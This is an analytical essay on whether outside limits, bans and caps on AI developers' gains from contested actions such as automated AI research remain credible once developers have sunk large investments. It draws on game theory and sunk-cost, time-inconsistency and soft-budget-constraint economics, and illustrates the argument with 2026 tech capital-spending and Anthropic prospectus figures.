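# Whether limits announced from outside still bind AI developers after they have invested

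## The question and the order of moves

An outside limit is a cap on what an AI developer may gain from a contested action. Someone other than the developer, such as a government, a rival company, a large customer or an organised public, announces the cap in advance. A contested action is one that the developer expects to profit from but whose safety or legitimacy people dispute. For example, a company might hand most of its AI research over to its own AI systems, or release a model that outsiders judge dangerous.

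Preparing for such a step can take years and a great deal of money, so a company may have already built the data centres and spent the money by the time it reaches a limit that sounded severe when announced. The question is whether the limit still changes what the company does. The answer is least obvious where nobody has the power to enforce the limit. Much of the theory is older than AI, because governments that tax factories and states that threaten one another face the same difficulty.

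### Four moves

In a hypothetical case, a company that trains large AI models wants its systems to do most of its research, and a government worries that this research would outrun human checks. The government moves first, announcing that a developer that automates its research may keep at most $5 billion of what this brings in and that the government will take the rest. The company then spends $10 billion preparing, mostly on a data centre. Once the data centre is ready, the company decides whether to automate its research. If it does, the government moves last and either collects the excess or lets the company keep it.

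Real events are less orderly than these four moves. Companies build before anyone has announced a limit, governments amend the limits they announced, and several developers prepare at once. The four moves still isolate the source of the problem, which is that the announcer states a limit before the developer invests and has to act on it afterward.

Six quantities are enough to describe the case.

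| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation cost (K) | What the developer spends before it can take the contested action | $10 billion |
| Remaining cost (c) | What the developer must still spend to take the action once it is ready | $1 billion, for power and staff |
| Alternative value (A) | What the preparations are worth if the developer does not take the action | $6 billion, from serving ordinary customers |
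| Unlimited gain (G) | What the action brings in if no limit applies | $20 billion |
| Permitted gain (L) | What the developer may keep if the limit applies | $5 billion |
| Credibility (q) | The probability, in the developer's eyes, that the announcer will apply the limit | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Both gains are counted before the company pays the remaining cost. The sunk cost is K minus A, here $4 billion, because the company can recover $6 billion of the $10 billion by using the data centre for other work. Credibility is the developer's belief and may be wrong. A company may put q near zero even when the government is fully resolved to collect.

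### Bans, pledges and declarations

A ban is the special case in which the permitted gain is zero. A law against releasing any model that can help someone design a pathogen would be a ban. A rule that lets the company sell the same model only to approved laboratories would be a limit on gain, because the company would still earn something from the release, but far less than on the open market. A company that fully expects enforcement has no reason to defy a ban, but under a limit on gain it may still come out ahead.

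Developers can also set limits on themselves. In a windfall clause, for example, a developer pledges in advance to give away a set share of any extremely large profits from AI. States can limit themselves too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had systems that made this easy. In such cases, the party that announces the limit is also the party it restrains, and it can change its mind without asking anyone. When a limit comes from outside, someone else announces and applies it, so the developer has to guess what that party will do.

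The last distinction is between enforceable limits and declarations. A statute that allows a regulator to fine a developer or withdraw its licence is an enforceable limit. A joint statement by several governments that no company should profit from automated AI research, with no inspector and no penalty, is a declaration, and so is a customer's warning that it "would not support" a release. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is likewise voluntary and has no legal force. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not itself affect the speaker's payoff and nobody can enforce it. But even a government with the legal power to collect the excess may prefer to leave it alone.

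### Would the threat be carried out?

To work out what the company will do, we use what game theorists call backward induction. We find the best choice at the last move, take it as given, then find the best choice at the move before, and so on back to the first move.

Suppose the company has built its data centre and the government must then choose whether to apply or waive the limit. Applying it would mean a long court fight with a firm whose models the army now relies on. The table gives the company's payoff in billions of dollars. The government's numbers only rank the outcomes, with higher numbers for those it prefers.

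| Outcome | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| The company refrains | 6 | 10 |
| The company goes ahead and the government applies the limit | 4 | 2 |
| The company goes ahead and the government waives the limit | 19 | 5 |

The company's figure of 4 is the $5 billion permitted under the limit minus the $1 billion it still has to spend. Its figure of 19 is the $20 billion available without the limit minus the same $1 billion. The $10 billion of preparation has already been spent in every row, so it does not affect the comparison.

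We can find the outcome by reasoning backwards from the government's choice. If the company goes ahead, the government gets 2 from applying the limit and 5 from waiving it, so it waives the limit. The company foresees this and expects 19 from going ahead and 6 otherwise, so it goes ahead and the announcement has no effect.

The same table can also be read another way, which shows why the order of moves needs care. If the company believes the threat, it compares 4 with 6 and refrains, and the government gets its 10 without having to act. Neither side has any reason to change its plan given the other's plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends entirely on a threat that the government would drop if the company went ahead anyway.

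The economist Reinhard Selten supplied the test that rules out such cases. A plan passes only if it would be the best course from every point the game could reach, including points the plan is meant to prevent. A threat therefore fails if the announcer would not carry it out when the moment came. Patell and Guest, citing Selten's 1975 paper, apply the same test to promises. They call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it. In game theory, adversaries believe this because upholding the commitment would be rational at the relevant time.

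Changing one number is enough to reverse the result. Suppose the government gets 6 from applying the limit, perhaps because the courts are quick and the treasury needs the money. It would then apply the limit, and the company would get 4 by going ahead, so it refrains. A credible limit announced early enough has most of its effect before this point, when the company decides whether to build. A company that expects the limit to apply would spend $10 billion to end up with something worth $6 billion, so it never builds. If it expects a waiver, it builds at once, because it would get $19 billion for the same outlay.

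Selten's strict test assumes that the company knows how the government ranks the outcomes. In practice the company has to guess, so q lies somewhere between zero and one. Patell and Guest allow that adversaries may believe a commitment even where it fails the game-theoretic criterion. Reputation is one reason. A government that faces a series of developers might punish the first to deter the rest, even when doing so leaves it worse off. By backward induction, this strategy fails if everyone knows which developer is last. The government spares that developer because there is no one left to deter, which removes the reason to punish the one before, and so on back to the first. Selten set out this puzzle with a chain store facing one new competitor after another. Most people find the logic sound but the conclusion hard to believe, and real firms do fight early entrants to build a reputation for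 toughness.

An announcer can also change the later choice itself. From here on, *commitment* means an arrangement made now that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. This is narrower than Patell and Guest's usage, in which the pledge itself is the commitment. The standard example, which also appears in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has made a commitment because he can no longer swerve, while one who only shouts that he will not swerve still can.

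### What companies spent in 2026

Outsiders cannot tell how much any company has spent on a particular contested action, because company accounts do not separate servers meant for automated research from those that answer customers' questions. The accounts do show total capital expenditure, which covers buildings, servers and other long-lived equipment. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. *Amazon,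 Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, an IBTimes Australia article citing the New York Times, reports that most of the money goes to AI.

The total has fallen slightly since July, when its upper end was $745 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its figure, and that its finance chief partly attributed this to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the AI market.

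The companies no longer cover all of this spending with cash from their operations. With Oracle included, they spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

The same five companies have committed to even larger payments in later years. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion, about $1.3 trillion of it for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, as relayed by IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* on 31 October. Not all of this is for data centres, and the companies do not report on the same basis. Morgan Stanley had earlier counted $1.1 trillion for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

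These promises are hard to classify among the six quantities. A company has not yet paid the rent on a data centre that opens in 2028, so the rent looks like a remaining cost. But if the company owes the rent whether or not it takes the contested action, refraining doesn't save that money, and the rent is effectively already spent. Only what the company could recover by subletting the building or using it for other work counts in favour of refraining.

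The alternative value of a data centre differs from firm to firm. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run public clouds and can rent spare computing power to others, but Meta, as IBTimes Australia points out, has no such business. Other things equal, a data centre that Meta built for a step it later gave up would therefore have a lower alternative value. That value also falls over time. According to Fitzgerald's extracts from Alphabet's earnings call, about 65% of the company's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI and Meta, so part of the cost of a developer's preparations may be on Oracle's books rather than the developer's own.

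### Two ways to fail

An outside limit can fail because the developer still finds the action worthwhile under it. If the government in the example set its ceiling at $8 billion instead of $5 billion, and the company were certain that the government would collect every dollar above that, going ahead would leave the company with $7 billion after the remaining cost. The alternative is worth $6 billion, so the company would go ahead. A limit that is sure to apply stops a prepared developer only if the permitted gain, minus the remaining cost, is less than the value of the alternative.

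A limit can also fail because the developer does not expect the announcer to apply it. If the ceiling is again $5 billion and the developer sees an even chance that it will be applied, the developer expects $12.5 billion from the action, halfway between $5 billion and $20 billion. That leaves $11.5 billion after the remaining cost, so it again goes ahead. The developer's doubt may come from time inconsistency, which means that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out once others have acted on it.

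The two failures need different fixes. The company was already certain of the $8 billion ceiling, so greater certainty would not make it work. A stricter limit would not fix the $5 billion ceiling, which the company doubted. If the government replaced that ceiling with an outright ban and the company still thought the chances even, the company would expect $10 billion from the action, keep $9 billion after the remaining cost, and still go ahead.

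## How money already spent weakens a limit

A developer that has not started building can save the whole cost of preparation by not building. Once it has built, it can recover only what its preparations would be worth in some other use. The same limit may therefore deter a developer before it builds but not afterwards, even if its belief in the limit never changes.

### Two conditions

Let E be the gain that the developer expects from the contested action before it pays any costs. It keeps L with probability q and G otherwise, so

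E = (1 − q)G + qL

A developer that cares only about its average result will prepare if E exceeds everything it would have to spend. The limit stops preparation if

E < K + c

Once the developer has paid K, that money no longer counts, and the choice is between paying c to gain E and keeping A. The limit stops the action after preparation only if

E < c + A

The alternative value, A, is normally smaller than the preparation cost, K. Otherwise the developer would build for its ordinary business, and a limit on the contested action would not keep it from building. The threshold is therefore lower after preparation than before it, by the sunk cost, K − A. If the expected gain lies between the two thresholds, the limit would have prevented the preparation but does not prevent the action.

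Steele (1996) derives the rule about past costs from opportunity cost, which is whatever one gives up by taking an action. Only costs that the decision can still avoid should count, including the benefits of the next best option. That is why A belongs in the second condition even though the developer never pays it to anyone.

Suppose that K is 100, c is 20, A is 30 and G is 200, all in billions of dollars. The developer needs an expected gain of 120 to start building, but only 50 to go ahead once it has built. If it is certain to face a cap of 60, it will not build, because it would spend 120 to earn 60. If it has already built, it will go ahead, because earning 60 at a further cost of 20 leaves 40, while putting the preparations to other use leaves 30. It then loses 60 overall, compared with 70 if it had stopped.

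The table adds a ban and a case in which the preparations are worth 90 in other uses instead of 30.

| | Before preparing | After preparing, A = 30 | After preparing, A = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain needed to go on | 120 | 50 | 110 |
| Does a certain cap of 60 stop the developer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credibility a ban needs | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Credibility a cap of 60 needs | 57% | Even certainty is too little | 64% |

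The spending raises the credibility that a ban needs by (K − A)/G. That increase is 35 percentage points when A is 30 and 5 points when A is 90. For a cap, the denominator is G − L, so the same sunk cost raises the required credibility more for a generous cap than for a ban.

A developer that knew it would face a cap of 60 would never have built, so developers end up between the two thresholds when their expectations fall after they have spent the money. The announcer may have spoken late or tightened an earlier limit, or a threat that nobody believed may have become believable. A developer is harder to stop once it has built. If it expected the full 200, a new limit had to take away 80 of that expected gain to stop it before building began, but has to take away 150 afterwards.

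Developers also build in stages, so the threshold falls gradually. If 30% of the money spent is recoverable at every stage, a developer that has spent 50 of the 100 will finish and act only if it expects more than 85. A cap of 60 that is certain to apply would still stop it. The cap loses its effect once the developer has spent about 86.

A high alternative value also has a drawback for the announcer. If the developer can find out whether the limit applies before it has to act, it can build, wait, and fall back on ordinary business if the limit does apply. With A at 30, a ban would then need 53% credibility to deter the developer from building, up from 40%. With A at 90, it would need 89%. Preparations that are easy to reuse make a prepared developer easier to stop, but they also make it cheaper to prepare in case the ban falls through.

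### Quasi-rents

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) examines this gap in ordinary contracts where one firm installs equipment for the benefit of another. It defines an asset's quasi-rent as its value minus its salvage value, which is what the asset would be worth in its next best use.

In their example, the owner of a printing press runs it for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The press has fixed costs of $4,000 a day (K) and costs $1,500 a day to operate (c), so the owner just breaks even. It would be worth $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere (A). The owner would not have installed the press for less than $5,500 a day, but once it is in place, keeping it running is worthwhile at any price above $2,500. The $3,000 difference is the quasi-rent.

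Klein and colleagues worry that a publisher that knows these figures can claim to be short of money and cut its offer, and the owner will have to accept. But if another publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the owner can refuse anything less, so only $2,000 of the quasi-rent is at risk.

Whoever announces an outside limit is in the publisher's position. The quasi-rent is the most a government could take from a prepared developer without making it stop. In the example above, this is 150, made up of 70 in sunk cost and 80 in profit that the developer would have made after paying for everything. A government that wants revenue from AI can collect nearly all of this without stopping the action, but to prevent the action it has to take more than 150.

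Klein and colleagues expect firms that foresee such treatment to make fewer specialised investments, so as not to be locked in, and note that this applies to private investment in politically unstable countries. Similarly, a developer that took an outside limit seriously would probably build less, or favour equipment it could use for something else. But firms sometimes want to be locked in. Cabral and Ross (2007), in *Are Sunk Costs a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that sunk costs can commit an entrant to stay in a market, and so lead established firms to react less aggressively.

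### The sunk-cost fallacy

The developer doesn't have to make a mistake for this to happen, since one that ignores its past spending entirely will still go ahead under a cap of 60. The sunk-cost fallacy is the error of letting K itself influence the decision. Two developers with the same E, c and A should make the same choice even if one has spent twice as much. If that developer is keener to go ahead just because it spent more, it commits the fallacy, and a limit would have to be even stricter to stop it.

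The best-known evidence that money already spent affects people's later choices comes from a theatre experiment. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) studied the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater. The seller charged them $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8, in random order, and explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer excluded six buyers who had come as couples, then counted colour-coded ticket stubs after each performance. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer significant.

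This evidence is better than most because it records real behaviour with real money, but it is limited. The groups had only 17 to 19 members each, and the early differences are significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test. The large discount also had almost exactly the same effect as the small one. If people were responding to the amount they had spent, the buyers who paid $8 should have stayed away more often than those who paid $13.

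Another of Arkes and Blumer's studies looks closer to the case of a prepared developer. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10%. When the project had not begun and would cost $1 million, only 10 of 60 were in favour, and the result was the same when it would cost $10 million. Arkes and Blumer attribute the difference to sunk cost. But the students with the nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for one more million, an option the other groups didn't have, and a low remaining cost is a good reason to continue. In a follow-up, students given the nearly finished project put its chance of financial success at 41%, so some of them may have thought the last million was worth risking.

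McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that in many situations it is rational to take past spending into account, because of what it reveals, what others will think, or shortages of money or time. A 2007 draft, quoted at length in Gwern's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, explains the first reason. If nobody knows how much a project will cost, a firm that has spent a lot without finishing can learn something about how much more it will need. Often it is closer to success. Past spending is uninformative only if the chance that the next dollar completes the project never changes.

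These reasons fit into the two conditions without putting K back into them. If past spending shows that the project is nearly finished, c is lower than the developer thought. If backing out would damage the company's reputation with investors, or if the company has no money left to start anything else, A is lower. The philosopher Doody defends a more personal version of the reputational reason, in which people reasonably want their lives to make a story without obvious misfortunes. A board that has publicly announced its data centres may feel something similar, though the effect on A would be hard to measure.

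It isn't clear whether the sunk-cost fallacy makes people more or less willing to finish a project. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) had people play a simple investment game with one cost to start a project and another to complete it. When players could see all the relevant figures, a high starting cost made them less willing to finish, as if they were adding it to the cost still to come. When they had to remember what the project was worth, the effect reversed, and a high starting cost made them roughly 20–30% more likely to finish. Baliga and Ely argue that a forgetful investor treats past spending as a clue to how promising the project once looked. They suggest that the same thing happens in companies when a new executive inherits a project without the information behind it.

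In field studies of sunk costs, selection can look like bias, because people who pay a high price may be those who value the thing most. Arkes and Blumer reduced that problem in their theatre study by setting the price only after a customer had asked for a season ticket.

Money already spent greatly weakens a limit on AI developers even without sunk-cost psychology, and it is doubtful whether the psychology adds to the effect. Gwern's review concludes that the convincing cases of sunk-cost behaviour are in organisations and probably have causes other than psychology. Its main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding although the British government privately thought it a commercial disaster. Political and legal obstacles kept both governments from pulling out. A penalty for stopping is a good reason to continue, and AI developers have signed contracts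 that impose such penalties.

### How much of the AI build-out is sunk

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) count committed capital among the reasons AI companies will not slow down. They write that the part already built "cannot be taken back". That is true, but it is a weaker reason than it seems, because in late 2026 a developer had plenty of other uses for a finished data centre.

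The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Less than a third went on serving customers, and at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If outsiders restricted some of that research, Anthropic could move the machines to other work, because it runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". It also says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. For such a company A may be close to K, and the column with A at 90 is the better guide.

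That reasoning works best for one company giving up one project. If a limit stopped automated research at every large developer, they would all offer their spare machines to the same customers, and the price of computing would fall. The alternative value would then be lower for each developer than it would calculate from its own accounts. A developer that moves machines from research to sales could also earn less from them each year, because customers may leave if its models fall behind.

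Money spent on a training run is harder to recover than money spent on the machines. When the run ends, the company can use the chips for other work, but the electricity and the researchers' time are gone, and it has only the model in return. If the dispute is about releasing that model, its alternative value is whatever the company can earn from it in permitted ways, perhaps by using it in-house or selling it to approved customers. A model trained for a single disputed purpose might be worth almost nothing if the company had to give that purpose up.

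Long purchase contracts are the largest item. An earlier, confidential version of the prospectus showed at least $518 billion of planned infrastructure spending over a decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

| Partner | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
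| Google | $111.1 billion | Payable regardless of usage |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Payable regardless of usage |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach |

Later reports give higher totals. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. MarketWatch arrived at $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that this figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen and is not comparable with the Reuters figure.

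Payments under such a contract are effectively already spent, like the rent on a data centre that has not yet opened. Suppose the remaining cost of 20 in the example is all for computing, and the developer has contracted to pay it whether or not it goes ahead. The venture still costs 120 in total, so the condition for preparing is the same. But refraining no longer saves the 20, so the expected gain the developer needs to go ahead falls from 50 to 30. A ban now needs 85% credibility to stop the developer, up from 75%. If the developer could resell half of the computing, the ban would need 80% credibility. The contract with xAI has much less of this effect, because Anthropic can get out of most of it within three months.

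Suppliers probably want such terms for the reason Klein and colleagues gave. A supplier that builds capacity for one large customer is like the owner of the printing press, because without a binding contract the customer could later demand a lower price. The contract protects the supplier by moving the sunk cost to the developer. Reuters reports two exceptions, a breach by Microsoft and a default on the Broadcom leases, and a cap on what Anthropic may earn from a disputed use of the machines does not fall under either.

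### Debt and limited liability

Fixed payments can also change the decision in a way the two conditions don't cover. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put into the company. If the company can't pay its debts, its lenders bear the rest of the loss. Shareholders of a company in trouble may therefore favour a gamble that is bad for the company as a whole.

After it has built, the developer in the example has 20 in cash, just enough for the remaining cost, and preparations worth 30 in other uses. It thinks a ban is 80% likely to apply. If it refrains, it has 50. If it goes ahead, it has a 20% chance of 200 and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 40, so without debt it refrains.

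Now suppose the company owes lenders 60. If it refrains, the lenders take the whole 50 and the shareholders get nothing. If it goes ahead and the ban does not apply, it repays the 60 and the shareholders keep 140. Going ahead is therefore worth 28 to the shareholders on average, and it cuts the lenders' expected repayment from 50 to 12. The company as a whole is worse off by 10, but managers who act for the shareholders will go ahead.

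| Debt | What shareholders keep if the company refrains | Credibility a ban needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 94% |
| 60 | 0 | Nothing short of certainty |

Debt has this effect because the ban is uncertain. If the company were certain that the ban would apply, shareholders would have no lucky outcome to hope for. So borrowing does the most harm to limits that are already doubtful. Lenders can foresee this and may refuse to lend or insist on a say in risky decisions. Managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy also have reason to be cautious. The numbers in the table are calculated as if neither lenders nor managers hold the company back.

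Limited liability also makes it harder to get developers to pay for the harm they cause. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) notes that the usual economic models of research races treat the sunk investment as the most a competitor can lose. Tan's own model of a race between states to build human-level AI adds a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. One way to restore the incentive to wait in that model is to make whoever deploys the system privately bear enough of the damage. But a company's shareholders lose no more from a damages claim that exceeds its assets than from one that equals them.

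An obvious objection is that the leading AI developers raise much of their money by selling shares, and they never have to pay that money back. Their shareholders would then bear the full cost of a failed gamble, and the top row of the table would apply. Anthropic looks like a good example. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Anthropic has also issued convertible notes, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* describes as loans that investors can swap for shares. However, thezvi treats these notes as already converted.

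The objection is right about ordinary debt but leaves out computing contracts. A supplier owed money whether or not the developer uses the computing power has much the same claim as a lender. If the 60 in the example were owed under a computing contract, the shareholders would face the same choice. Thezvi puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash.

These payments are spread over many years, however, and Anthropic is far from the bottom row of the table. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that pace, and its cash alone would cover more than a year of such payments. Its shareholders have a lot to lose and so little reason to gamble. That could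 change if revenue stopped growing while the payments kept rising.

The contracts already create a milder pressure, because Anthropic needs much more revenue to pay for what it has ordered. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is right, a limit on automated research would reduce the income Anthropic needs to pay its suppliers. Forgoing that research would then be worth less to Anthropic than the resale value of its machines suggests, especially if competitors went ahead.

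Selling shares to the public also adds some pressure. The listing could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times. A company that expects to need more capital later has to care about its share price. But the new shareholders could hardly force the company to go ahead, since the seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint.

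Some of Anthropic's suppliers might also be more patient than a bank. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and would lose money if they pushed it into bankruptcy over unpaid bills. They could agree to postpone payments if a limit reduced its income. But they would have idle machines if Anthropic stopped using them, so they might prefer that it continue despite the limit.

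## Why whoever announced a limit may not apply it

Once a developer has built its data centre, a government that enforces its announced limit has to shut down something that could produce goods, wages and taxes, whereas before it only had to discourage an investment. The government may then prefer to let the contested action go ahead, even if it thinks the action is just as dangerous as before.

### The flood plain

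Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave this problem its standard form. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, society does better to pay for dams and levees than to let the houses flood. People would not live there if they knew the government would never pay for flood protection. But they know it will pay once they and others have built, so unless a law forbids building, they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams.

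The government in this example never announces anything, but *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) describes a version in which policymakers warn that flood victims will get no help. People build anyway, the river floods, and after a public outcry the policymakers compensate everyone in full. Later builders ignore the warning because they remember the compensation.

Nobody has to be foolish or dishonest for this to happen. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that has fixed aims, shares them with society and knows what its policies will do. The trouble comes from the order of the decisions. Let p be the policy, x the amount that people build when they expect that policy, and S how well society does. For a government that chooses in advance, a change in policy affects S in two ways:

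dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp)

The term ∂S/∂p is the direct effect of the policy, and the rest is its effect through what people build. A government that chooses after the houses are built can no longer change x, so it considers only the direct effect. This simplifies Kydland and Prescott's condition, which also includes what people do in a later period. The early and late choices agree only if expected policy doesn't affect building, or if society doesn't care how much people build.

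Patents show that governments can resist the temptation to go back on an announced policy. Once an invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone use it immediately. Yet Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously propose this, because inventors need to be promised a reward before they start work. Patent law sets that reward in advance, and governments mostly honour it.

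### The same argument for an AI limit

Suppose a government threatens to ban automated AI research, which it expects to do harm worth 20. Preparing for the research uses up money, power and engineers that could have produced 25 elsewhere. Once the developer is ready, the research would bring the country output, jobs and tax revenue worth 30. The argument that the government will relent has four premises:

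1. Before the developer builds, the country is better off without the project. It would gain 30 but lose 25 in preparation and 20 in harm, so it would end up 15 worse off.
2. After the developer has built, the 25 is gone whatever happens. Applying the ban prevents harm worth 20 and destroys output worth 30.
3. The government then does whatever is best from that point on.
4. The developer foresees all this.

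The developer therefore builds, and the government drops the ban. With these costs, the same thing happens whenever the output is worth between 20 and 45. If it were worth more than 45, the country would gain from the project even after paying for everything, so the ban would have been a mistake from the start and dropping it would do no damage.

The claim that the ban destroys 30 is the easiest to doubt, at least for a single developer. The loss is that large only if the machines and staff would stand idle, and a company like Anthropic could move them to other work. If the machines could produce 15 in ordinary work, the ban would destroy only 15. That is less than the harm it prevents, so the government would apply it. The government is therefore more willing to enforce a limit when a developer's preparations are valuable in other uses.

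If a ban covered every large developer, their spare machines would be worth less and the loss would be closer to 30. Similarly, no government builds a dam for one house, so a homeowner on the flood plain who counts on protection is counting on the neighbours to build too.

How much a country loses by applying a limit also depends on the kind of limit. If a developer goes ahead under a cap on its gains, the country keeps the output and the government collects money, so the government has less reason to relent. If the cap is so strict that a prepared developer stops, the country loses as much as it would under a ban. It also matters who announced the limit, because a rival company loses nothing when a competitor's project shuts down.

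The premise that the government does what is best from then on treats it as one person adding up gains and losses. But employees and shareholders know what they would lose from a ban, while the people it protects may never find out. This makes the government more likely to relent than if it only compared the totals. An independent regulator whose only job is to prevent harm would be less likely to relent, because it would count the 20 and ignore the 30. Buol and Vaughan argue similarly that policymakers who are relatively independent of politics can resist pressure from flood victims who ignored the warnings. A government may also hold firm so that people believe its next limit.

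The developer doesn't need perfect foresight either, since Kydland and Prescott's result requires only partial predictability. Suppose the developer thinks the government is equally likely to later put the harm anywhere between 10 and 40. If the ban would destroy 30, the government applies it only when it puts the harm above 30, so the ban's credibility is one third. In the previous section's example, a ban needed at least 40% credibility to keep the developer from building. If reusing the machines reduced the loss to 15, credibility would rise to 83%, enough to stop the prepared developer in that example whether its preparations were worth 30 or 90 in other uses.

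### Projects that nobody will stop paying for

The economist János Kornai found a related problem in socialist economies, where state firms ran up losses because they knew the state would cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. Most explanations were political, such as the wish to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up covering a borrower's losses.

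In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank for money, and the bank can't tell whether the project is good. A good project costs 1 and pays off after one period. A poor one returns nothing until the bank puts in another 1, and then returns, say, 1.5. The bank loses 0.5 overall, but once it has spent the first 1, spending another brings back 1.5, so it provides the second 1. Entrepreneurs with poor projects know this and apply anyway, because they benefit personally from finishing a project. If the bank could commit to stopping after the first period, they would not apply.

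Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to spread the money over several banks. A bank with nothing left to lend has to bring in a second one, which takes a share of the return. The first bank has less reason to monitor the project, which is therefore worth less. If the return falls below 1, refinancing no longer pays, and entrepreneurs with poor projects don't apply. But spreading the money also discourages good projects that take a long time. The model has a second outcome, with large banks and long projects, in which everyone can be better off even though the banks also finance some poor projects.

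A government deciding whether to ban a finished AI project is in the same position as the single bank, because a ban would recover none of the earlier spending.

### The debate about rescuing AI companies

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the US government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen" for AI infrastructure. Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry* that she soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking this. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout* reports that on the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort". Altman later denied wanting government guarantees, according to the newsletter article *Has OpenAI become too big to fail*.

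The Trump administration responded with the kind of announcement that time inconsistency puts in doubt. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials who ruled out the idea.

Sacks gave a reason to believe him: "If one fails, others will take its place." Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, likewise rejects the comparison with banks, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. But Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, writes that OpenAI's infrastructure deals with countries and its partnerships across American business had made the failure of leading developers feel unthinkable. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself in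 this way so that the government would have to step in.

Sacks's argument is good when one company fails and its competitors are healthy, but a limit on automated research would hit all the leading developers together, and their finances are connected. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals since 2023 that combined about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt with $1.4 trillion in future revenue commitments. In such deals, companies invest in their own customers, who borrow more and spend the money on computing. If demand falls, losses spread from one company to the next.

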